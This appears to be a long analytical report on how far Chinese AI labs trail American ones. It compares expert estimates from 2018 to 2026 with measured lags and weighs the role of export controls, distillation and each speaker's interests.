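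These people have an interest in persuading Washington to sell more chips, and Anthropic has an interest in the opposite policy, yet they agree about the shortage. Their statements are good evidence that more chips would help Chinese labs, but they don't show how many months the shortage sets those labs back.

### If AI speeds up AI research

A compute lead could matter much more if AI systems did most of the research, because chips would then run the researchers as well as the experiments. Anthropic expects this, while Rhodium Group describes an opposing camp, including Jensen Huang, that sees self-improving AI as another step in normal development.

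There are signs that AI already helps with research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. It is harder to tell how much this speeds up research as a whole. The evaluation organisation METR assessed the effect at Anthropic in November, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the public version, according to Globaia.

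Suppose the leader's AI researchers raise its yearly efficiency gain from threefold to sixfold, while the follower's stays at threefold and both sides' compute grows fourfold a year. A tenfold gap in effective compute would grow to 20-fold after one year, 40-fold after two and 80-fold after three. The lag would grow much more slowly, from 11 months to a little over 11 after one year, 14 after two and 17 after three, because the leader would pass each level faster and each month of lag would cover a larger difference in ability. Someone who tracked only the lag could miss the change for a year.

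Whether a lead would compound like this depends on what limits research. Economists summarize this in one number, the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster, and if it is below 1, the feedback fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Several bottlenecks could hold the leader back. A million AI researchers have to divide a problem, coordinate and combine their results, and some steps must wait for others, so ten times as many researchers might produce only two or three times as much progress. Ding points to an OpenAI experiment in which a team of three let AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up poor code.

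Some of the most valuable improvements also seem to help only in very large training runs. This would slow self-improvement for every lab, because labs would have to wait for more chips before they could benefit from better ideas, but it would hurt a lab with a tenth of the compute most.

A follower that can see the results could still copy them, as DeepSeek did after o1. American labs have so far sold access to most of their best models within months. If they kept the strongest ones for their own research, Chinese labs would have nothing to distil and much less to learn from, and would have to rely on their own compute.

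## How did experts and the public see China's position from 2022 to 2024?

Before ChatGPT, many prominent people in technology and policy expected China to match or overtake the United States in AI within about ten years. In 2023 and early 2024, a common estimate was that China was two or three years behind, although Epoch AI later measured a lag of no more than 14 months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had given the two-to-three-year estimate, but by December 2024 he said that China had caught up.

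### Why many experts expected China to lead

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, made the best-known case that China would lead the world in AI. His book *AI Superpowers* forecast that this would happen within a decade, according to Pressman and Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018). Lee thought China could pull ahead in business uses of AI in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*.

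Lee explained the reasoning in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*. He said AI had moved from an era of discovery to one of implementation. Most practitioners already knew the important algorithms, so success would depend on speed, hard work, capital and data. In his view, Google probably had more users than the Chinese company Tencent, but Tencent knew more about each of its own users because they used its WeChat app for messages, shopping, payments and much else.

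Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* describes a talk in which Lee added that most applications needed only young engineers, whom China had in large numbers. Chinese companies also had more state support and lighter regulation, and had attracted 48% of the previous year's venture capital for AI, compared with 38% for American companies.

Lee invests in Chinese technology companies, so he had a financial interest in this view. The forecast also assumed there would be no big breakthroughs. In The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, considered the alternative, in which new breakthroughs like deep learning in the next decade would give the United States the advantage. One such breakthrough, the transformer, had already happened, but most people saw its importance only when they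 used ChatGPT.

US officials took the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI seriously. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its March 2021 *Final Report Executive Summary* that China could surpass the United States within ten years "if current trends do not change". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". They asked for $40 billion in federal money for AI research as a "modest down payment".

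The commission's 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). All three sell cloud computing and stood to gain from federal spending on AI. The commission also wanted to change the trends it described, so its warning was not a neutral prediction.

In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) went further and called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI. The phrase was Schmidt's, and he had also reviewed the paper, so it added little independent support. Much of the evidence came from consumer products. The Chinese speech company iFlytek had 700 million users, almost twice as many as Apple's Siri. WeChat Pay had 900 million Chinese users, while Apple Pay had 44 million in the United States, where two-thirds of people still relied on credit cards.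 Chinese companies also led in face recognition. This evidence concerned the use of AI and did not measure large language models, which American labs were already building.

Some were sceptical even then. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* how quickly the idea of a contest had spread. A Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. They also quoted Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025.

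Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Ding thought people exaggerated China's abilities. Ding testified to the Senate in 2023 that China was weak at spreading technologies, disputing the strength Lee had based his argument on. Lee was talking mainly about popular apps and Ding about the whole economy, so both could be partly right.

### How ChatGPT and the chip controls changed opinion

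OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In February 2023, The New York Times' *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT* (2023) described Chinese technology entrepreneurs as "shocked and demoralized". It blamed censorship, heavier state control and a reluctance to invest for the long term. Only a few years earlier, supportive policies had been one reason to expect China to rise, according to the version in The Straits Times, *Why China didn't invent ChatGPT* (2023).

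Chinese scientists and officials also spoke frankly about the setback. Jiang, in the South China Morning Post, quoted Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on the need for visionary leaders, excellent teams and a lot of money. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said China would have to wait for results comparable to ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China’s Race to Become an AI Superpower*. A year after ChatGPT's release, the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, still described American companies as leading the field.

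Investors seemed more optimistic. *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had announced their own chatbots and that shares in Chinese AI companies had soared. The rise in share prices is weak evidence of how investors judged the gap, because a Chinese chatbot could make money at home even if it was much worse than ChatGPT. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China, and the government reportedly shut down workarounds (Fortune, 2023).

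ChatGPT mainly changed views of where China stood, and the chip controls changed views of whether it could catch up. Schmidt told a Harvard audience in October 2023 that China had lost access to the best chips, "so they're having trouble keeping up" (Harvard Gazette, *A tech warning*, 2023). He also said Chinese developers were struggling to find enough Chinese-language training data.

People had expected China to win mainly because of its data. The data Lee had in mind, such as payments and clicks, help a company recommend products or judge a borrower. But a language model needs enormous amounts of good text, which WeChat's payment records don't provide.

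### The argument that China's strength was an illusion

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, made the most detailed case against China's chances. OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned the Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China was too far behind to take advantage.

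Chinese researchers said that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Some famous Chinese models were also weaker than they looked. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, and users later found that it made errors in basic arithmetic and translation.

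They also argued that Chinese labs depended on foreign research and hardware. They compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. Of the Chinese language models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones.

Chinese developers also faced stricter rules than American ones. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Rules from January 2023 required companies to "dispel rumors" that their products spread. A draft from April would have required them to verify that their training data was true, which is hardly possible for text collected from the whole web.

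China did depend on American chips, and the Chinese models examined were weak. But the judgment that China was "years, not months" behind was too pessimistic by Epoch AI's later measure, perhaps because a follower can stay very close to the leader with much less effort, as a cyclist does in a slipstream.

Toner, Xiao and Ding also judged China by its established institutions, at a time when Moonshot and DeepSeek were just starting out. In May, a month before their essay appeared, Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported that a Chinese hedge fund owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and planned to build large models. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded DeepSeek.

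### Two or three years behind

In October 2023, Schmidt said that China was "a couple years behind" but that "they're going to win". Quoting only one of these judgements would misrepresent him.

In May 2024 Schmidt was more confident. He told Bloomberg that the United States was ahead of China by "two or three years probably", which "in my world is an eternity" (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). Analytics India Magazine reported that he gave the same estimate at a conference on national competitiveness, where he warned that early regulation could harm the American position. Neither account gives a measurement to support the estimate.

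Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave a similar figure on a podcast in April 2024. He said that China was two years behind and that American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" companies such as Alibaba, according to Le's *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*. Tsai also expected China to learn to make advanced chips itself in the long run.

The host ran Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held $3.5 billion of Alibaba shares at the end of 2023, according to NBIM's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024). A company chairman would normally want to impress such a large shareholder, so the admission is fairly credible. But Alibaba also wanted to buy American chips, so it had reason to stress the harm the controls were doing. Tsai was speaking about Chinese AI in general and did not name the models he was comparing.

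### Liang Wenfeng on originality and chips

In July 2024, two months after the release of DeepSeek V2, Liang told Waves that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but "the real gap is between originality and imitation", in the translation from CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster. If that did not change, he said, China would always be a follower.

This gap differs from a lag in benchmark scores, because a lab could match every American model within a month and still never have an important idea of its own. Liang also described as a weakness what Lee had counted as a strength. Chinese investors and large companies had thought the gap was too large and recommended "sticking to applications", according to the translation published by the Australian university UTS (2025).

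Liang himself had tried to raise venture capital for DeepSeek and failed, the investor Kevin Xu said in *DeepSeek*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. Liang's hedge fund paid for the work instead.

Liang also estimated that, because of the gap in methods, the best Chinese models needed on average four times as much compute as American ones for similar results, according to CIW's *DeepSeek and the Reluctant Disruptor*. Combined with the fivefold American lead in advanced chips that AI Futures Project estimated for 2024, this would give a 20-fold gap in effective compute. If effective compute at the frontier was growing 12-fold a year, that gap would mean a lag of a little over 14 months, and if it was growing 50-fold, about nine months. Liang's estimate therefore fits the lower end of "one or two years" much better than the upper end.

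The other obstacle Liang named was the ban on advanced chips. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that he was still calling computing resources the biggest gap in July 2026. Liang also had a recruiting motive for stressing originality. Xu pointed out that his rare interviews always doubled as recruitment, and DeepSeek could offer people the chance to do original work when competing with richer companies.

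### Warnings that the gap was closing

In 2023, the loudest warnings about China came from people who wanted less regulation or more military spending. These warnings relied on little evidence about Chinese language models. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the US military, called the American position "relatively precarious" in May. He also told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

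The evidence improved in 2024. DeepSeek V2, released in May, was so cheap to use that it set off a price war among Chinese developers. In the interview that MR Online also translated, Liang said DeepSeek had started the price war by accident. A low price shows that a model is cheap to run or that its owner will accept losses, but it doesn't show that the model is as capable as the best American ones. Stronger evidence came in November, when DeepSeek showed an early version of R1. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reported that this version beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks and called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

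Schmidt changed his mind in the same month. He told another Harvard audience on 18 November that the United States was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. He was more cautious when speaking to Bloomberg, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He said new models had convinced him that he was wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind, and that "it looks like they've caught up or they're very close behind". He named Alibaba's Qwen and a model that the transcript spells "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. Seven months earlier, Alibaba's chairman had said China was two years behind.

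On 15 December Schmidt told ABC News that China had caught up "in the last six months in a way that is remarkable", this time naming DeepSeek. The company had not yet released V3 or the full R1, so he was probably relying on the early version of R1. He was less reliable on the causes. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said Chinese companies had matched American hardware with powerful chips of their own, but DeepSeek was training V3 on Nvidia's H800s.

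By other measures, such as investment, the United States still had a large lead. Ray Perrault, who directs the steering committee of Stanford's AI Index, told the Associated Press that the investment gap was "actually widening". Fortune (2025) gives the totals as $67.2 billion for the United States and $7.8 billion for China, a ratio of almost nine to one.

| Speaker and date | China's position | What the speaker compared | Speaker's interest |
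|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | At least two or three years behind | Language models | Wanted the US to regulate AI |
| Schmidt, October 2023 | A couple of years behind, but will win | AI in general | Invested in AI companies, including Anthropic |
| Tsai, April 2024 | Two years behind | AI in general | Alibaba needed chips and foreign investors |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | Two or three years behind | AI in general | As above, and opposed early regulation |
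| Liang, July 2024 | Behind in originality more than in time | Research | Was recruiting, and needed chips |
| Schmidt, November 2024 | Level or very close | Newly released language models | As above, and was promoting a book on AI |

Schmidt was right that the gap was closing, but he overstated its size in May 2024 and probably understated it that December. The measured lag was 14 months in May and about four months when R1 came out in January 2025.

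His policy advice changed much less than his estimates. Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 he opposed a six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China". In May 2024, when he thought the United States was years ahead, he warned against regulating too early. In December, when he thought the lead had gone, he told ABC News that the most important thing was to make sure the West won, with "more money, more hardware, more people".

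## How did those views change in 2025 and 2026?

Opinion swung between alarm and reassurance several times in these two years, while China's measured lag mostly stayed between two and nine months. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and again after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, prominent commentators said that China had caught up. By late November 2026, news outlets were warning that Chinese labs could fall nine months behind. The best-known estimates of 2025 and 2026 mostly understated the gap, whereas those of 2023 and early 2024 had overstated it.

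### DeepSeek R1 and the Sputnik comparison

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its free app soon topped the App Store charts. On 26 January the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. Hetzner (2025) wrote in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* that China seemed to have caught up and might be about to take the lead.

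The next day Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss of any company on Wall Street, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The shares fell by about 17%. Investors feared that if good models needed far fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. The fall therefore mainly reflected expectations about demand for chips, and is weak evidence of which country investors thought was ahead.

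Within days, Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had produced a model close to "US models 7-10 months older", at roughly the cost that the industry's normal progress would predict. His estimate measures the time between the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that of DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1. Their releases were only six months apart.

Amodei thought V3 was the real achievement, although it had caused much less public excitement a month earlier. R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning, which was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. For a short time, several companies could therefore build good reasoning models cheaply. Amodei also suspected that R1 attracted attention because users could see its reasoning, which OpenAI hid in o1.

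In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that people were "way overreacting". He said the new development was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, similarly said in February that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve".

Both men run competitors of DeepSeek, and Amodei was also arguing for stricter export controls. But later events support two of his main points. He called Nvidia's fall "baffling", arguing that companies respond to cheaper training by building better models, not by buying fewer chips. Four American companies later planned $650 billion of capital spending for 2026. Amodei also guessed that the major American labs had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected that gap to grow greatly.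 The leading American developers now have about ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones.

R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The top American score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 143 in December, so R1 came out a little over four months after the last American frontier model it outscored, but only five weeks after the first one that outscored it. Epoch AI's minimum lag of four months matches the longer interval.

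### Jensen Huang's two statements

On 5 November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) linked the warning to frustration with calls for regulation in the United States. Huang complained that new state rules could multiply there, and he pointed to China's cheaper energy.

Hours later, Nvidia released a milder statement in which Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI", according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*.

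A forecast of who will win and a statement about who is ahead can both be true, as with Eric Schmidt's two judgements in October 2023. But "nanoseconds" greatly understated the gap. The best Chinese models then scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points below the American leader. American models had passed 145 around the beginning of April, so China was about seven months behind.

US government testers still saw a gap. In September, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released the day after Huang spoke. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but said it still trailed the leading American models.

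### Chinese researchers on their chances

In January 2026, a moderator in Beijing asked four leading Chinese researchers how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. ChinaTalk published a translation of their answers in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

- **Yao Shunyu of Tencent**, who had worked at OpenAI, called the probability "quite high". Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it. But China would have to solve its problems with lithography and chip software, win business customers abroad, and find more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas.
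- **Lin Junyang of Alibaba** said 20%, and called even that "very optimistic". He estimated that the United States had ten to 100 times as much compute and used a huge amount of it for research into the next generation of models. His own team needed most of its compute just to meet its delivery commitments.
- **Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology** gave no number. He recalled that China had caught up quickly in internet applications, and was more hopeful about consumer products than about business software.
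- **Tang Jie of Zhipu** gave no number either. He acknowledged a gap in research, especially at company labs, but thought that younger Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks.

The coverage made the panel sound more pessimistic than it was. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu saw only a slim chance of catching up, although Tencent's speaker had called the chance of leading "quite high". *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* (an analysis by Liu for CNN) quoted Lin as saying "below 20 percent", slightly lower than in ChinaTalk's translation.

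Leading is also much harder than catching up. A Chinese company could stay one month behind for five years and never be the most advanced. If five American and five Chinese labs all had equal chances of leading, the probability of a Chinese leader would be 50%, so Lin's estimate of 20% implies that American labs have a large advantage but China still has a chance.

An analyst cited by Semafor suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200. That may be partly true, but the measurements also justified some caution. By mid-January, the best Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index had barely risen since July, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. The American lead had grown from about 3 points at R1's release to about 9, and Chinese models were roughly nine months behind. These scores are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that China lost ground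 in a year when many headlines celebrated its progress.

Hassabis took a more positive view of China in the same month, telling CNBC that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind" and closer than people had expected one or two years earlier (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). He was correct, but a gap of "months" would have been correct at almost any time since 2023.

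### "Effectively closed" in April, eight months behind in May

In April 2026, Stanford HAI's AI Index said the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". It also said the two countries' models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Business Today described the old gap as a strategic buffer that American policymakers had counted on.

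On 1 May, CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, published a very different result. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* noted that V4 was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

The claim that the lead changed hands also depends on the measure. Stanford HAI based it on Arena's user ratings, but on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models may at times have given the answers users liked best without being the most capable.

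### Kimi K3 and the second shock

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the South China Morning Post reported that Anthropic was calling for tighter export controls. Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

The warning looked mild after K3. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had come first in Arena's test of web-page code. It had also overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking, at a 40% lower price. Axios noted that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

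Within a week, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had shrunk from three years or more in 2022 to months, and now seemingly to weeks. Chow wrote that Washington had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

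The claim that the gap was "weeks" had some support, since K3 was five to seven weeks behind American models on the Intelligence Index. But it was about five months behind on the ECI and much worse at hacking.

The results on hacking corrected the July headlines. The Decoder reported that they fitted the earlier British estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, which was based on older models. Clark (2026) explained in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and that the institute was still waiting for K3's weights.

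The correction also had weaknesses. CAISI warned that K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas. AISI also cautioned against complacency, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX had released new models. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

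Confidence in China remained high into October. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that DeepSeek's breakthrough had cut the gap from two or three years to two or three months. Epoch AI had measured a gap of at most 14 months, so his starting figure was too high. The article also quoted more doubtful views. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, said that Chinese models were weaker at difficult reasoning and at using tools. Tang Jie wanted more breakthroughs to originate in China.

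### Where the nine-month forecast came from

Opinion turned again after the US government restricted the renting of American chips in November. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware published Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Its full headline said that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind and that Chinese labs were under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

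The figure comes from an article in The Information, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, which Michael Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. In internal discussions in October, before the government announced the new rule, DeepSeek researchers put the gap at about three to six months. They thought it could widen to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely.

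The forecast was therefore conditional, and it left out the loss of rented chips. Its estimate that the gap would grow by three to six months is plausible, because it is close to the three to five months that a threefold saving from distillation would be worth, as calculated in the earlier section on computing power. A wider gap would also have a precedent, since Chinese models were about nine months behind in January 2026, when Hassabis described them as close.

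Other reports dealt with the rule itself. According to Parekh, Moonshot accessed the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China and has abandoned a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. One researcher at a leading Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. Better safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model about a quarter of the size. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas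 computing power.

A longer interval between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot's models are three months behind at release and come out six months apart, its lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. If they come out 12 months apart, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. Other Chinese labs would release models in between, so China's overall lag would grow less. But a lab that lost most of its compute would probably be more than three months behind at release.

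### Estimates against measurements

The table compares the main estimates with the lag at the time. The measured figures for November 2025 and January 2026 are calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

| Speaker and date | Estimate | What the speaker compared | Speaker's interest | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | 7 to 10 months | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by training date | Competes with DeepSeek; wanted stricter controls | 9.8 months for V3 (Intelligence Index); about 4 for R1 (ECI) |
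| Huang, November 2025 | "Nanoseconds", but China will win | AI in general | Sells chips; opposed new regulation | About 7 months (ECI) |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | "A matter of months" | Chinese and Western models | Runs a competing lab | About 9 months (ECI) |
| Stanford HAI, April 2026 | "Effectively closed" | Users' preferences in Arena | No obvious commercial interest | About 5 months (ECI); 8 (CAISI) |
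| Chow, July 2026 | Weeks | Newly released models | Alibaba owns the newspaper | 1.2 to 1.6 months (Intelligence Index); about 5 (ECI) |
| Zhang, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Large models | Heads a Chinese AI institute | 2 to 6 months (Progress Index) |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | 3 to 6 months | The best models | Were speaking internally | 2 to 6 months (Progress Index) |

The range for October reflects one release. K3 was 95 days behind when it came out and about six months behind by the time Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The upper end of the range is too high if another Chinese lab had already passed K3.

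Amodei and the DeepSeek researchers came closest to the actual gap. They gave numbers that could have turned out wrong, and they knew how labs train these models. The DeepSeek researchers also had little reason to impress anyone, although whoever described their discussions to a journalist may have had a motive. Huang's "nanoseconds" was the furthest off, though he probably didn't mean it as a measurement. Stanford HAI was right about users' preferences, but readers who took its phrase to mean equal ability underestimated the gap by several months.

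### Why opinion swings more than the measurements

One reason is that models arrive in jumps. Before K3, Moonshot's best model was Kimi K2.6, whose ECI score an American model had passed eight months earlier. In one day, K3 reduced Moonshot's lag to about five months. The lag then gradually grew again, but this made no headlines until K3 had dropped to ninth place. People who follow AI mainly through big releases therefore notice when the lag shrinks but miss its gradual growth.

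The jump explains when the alarm over K3 began, but not how great the alarm was, since the lead shrank from eight months to five but did not disappear. Jumps also do not explain why V3 got so little notice in December 2024, even though Amodei considered it more important than R1. A free app, visible reasoning and a stock market crash probably did more to change opinion in January 2025 than R1's scores did.

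Estimates of the gap in spring 2026 also disagreed mostly because they measured "behind" in different ways, not because China had suddenly fallen back. Stanford HAI reported a gap of 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence, an investment research service, put it at 9% in May, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. In the same weeks, CAISI reported a gap of eight months. Stanford's figure is based on which answers people prefer, and CAISI's on which tasks models can solve.

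In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that anyone who wants American labs to slow down for safety should ask how large the gap would be if they did. They separate what China can achieve with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources. If much of China's progress comes from American models, Chinese labs would slow down when American labs did, and a three-month lag today would be a poor guide to how soon China could overtake the United States.

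Companies and agencies can also benefit from sounding alarmed or reassuring. Huang made both of his statements on the same day, so a change in Chinese models can't explain the difference. The alarming statement supported his case against regulation and could also help Nvidia argue that export controls had failed. The milder statement may have reassured officials and investors. But self-interest could explain either statement, which makes this explanation hard to disprove, and Huang may simply have spoken carelessly the first time.

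Anthropic's record suggests that interests shape policy advice more than they shape estimates of the gap. In January 2025, Amodei called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated", while in July 2026 the company said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly. Both times, the request was for stricter export controls. On the panel in Beijing, speakers whose companies had a similar interest also gave different estimates. Alibaba and Tencent would both have benefited from buying H200s, but Alibaba's Lin thought a 20% chance of leading was very optimistic, while Tencent's Yao called the chance quite high.
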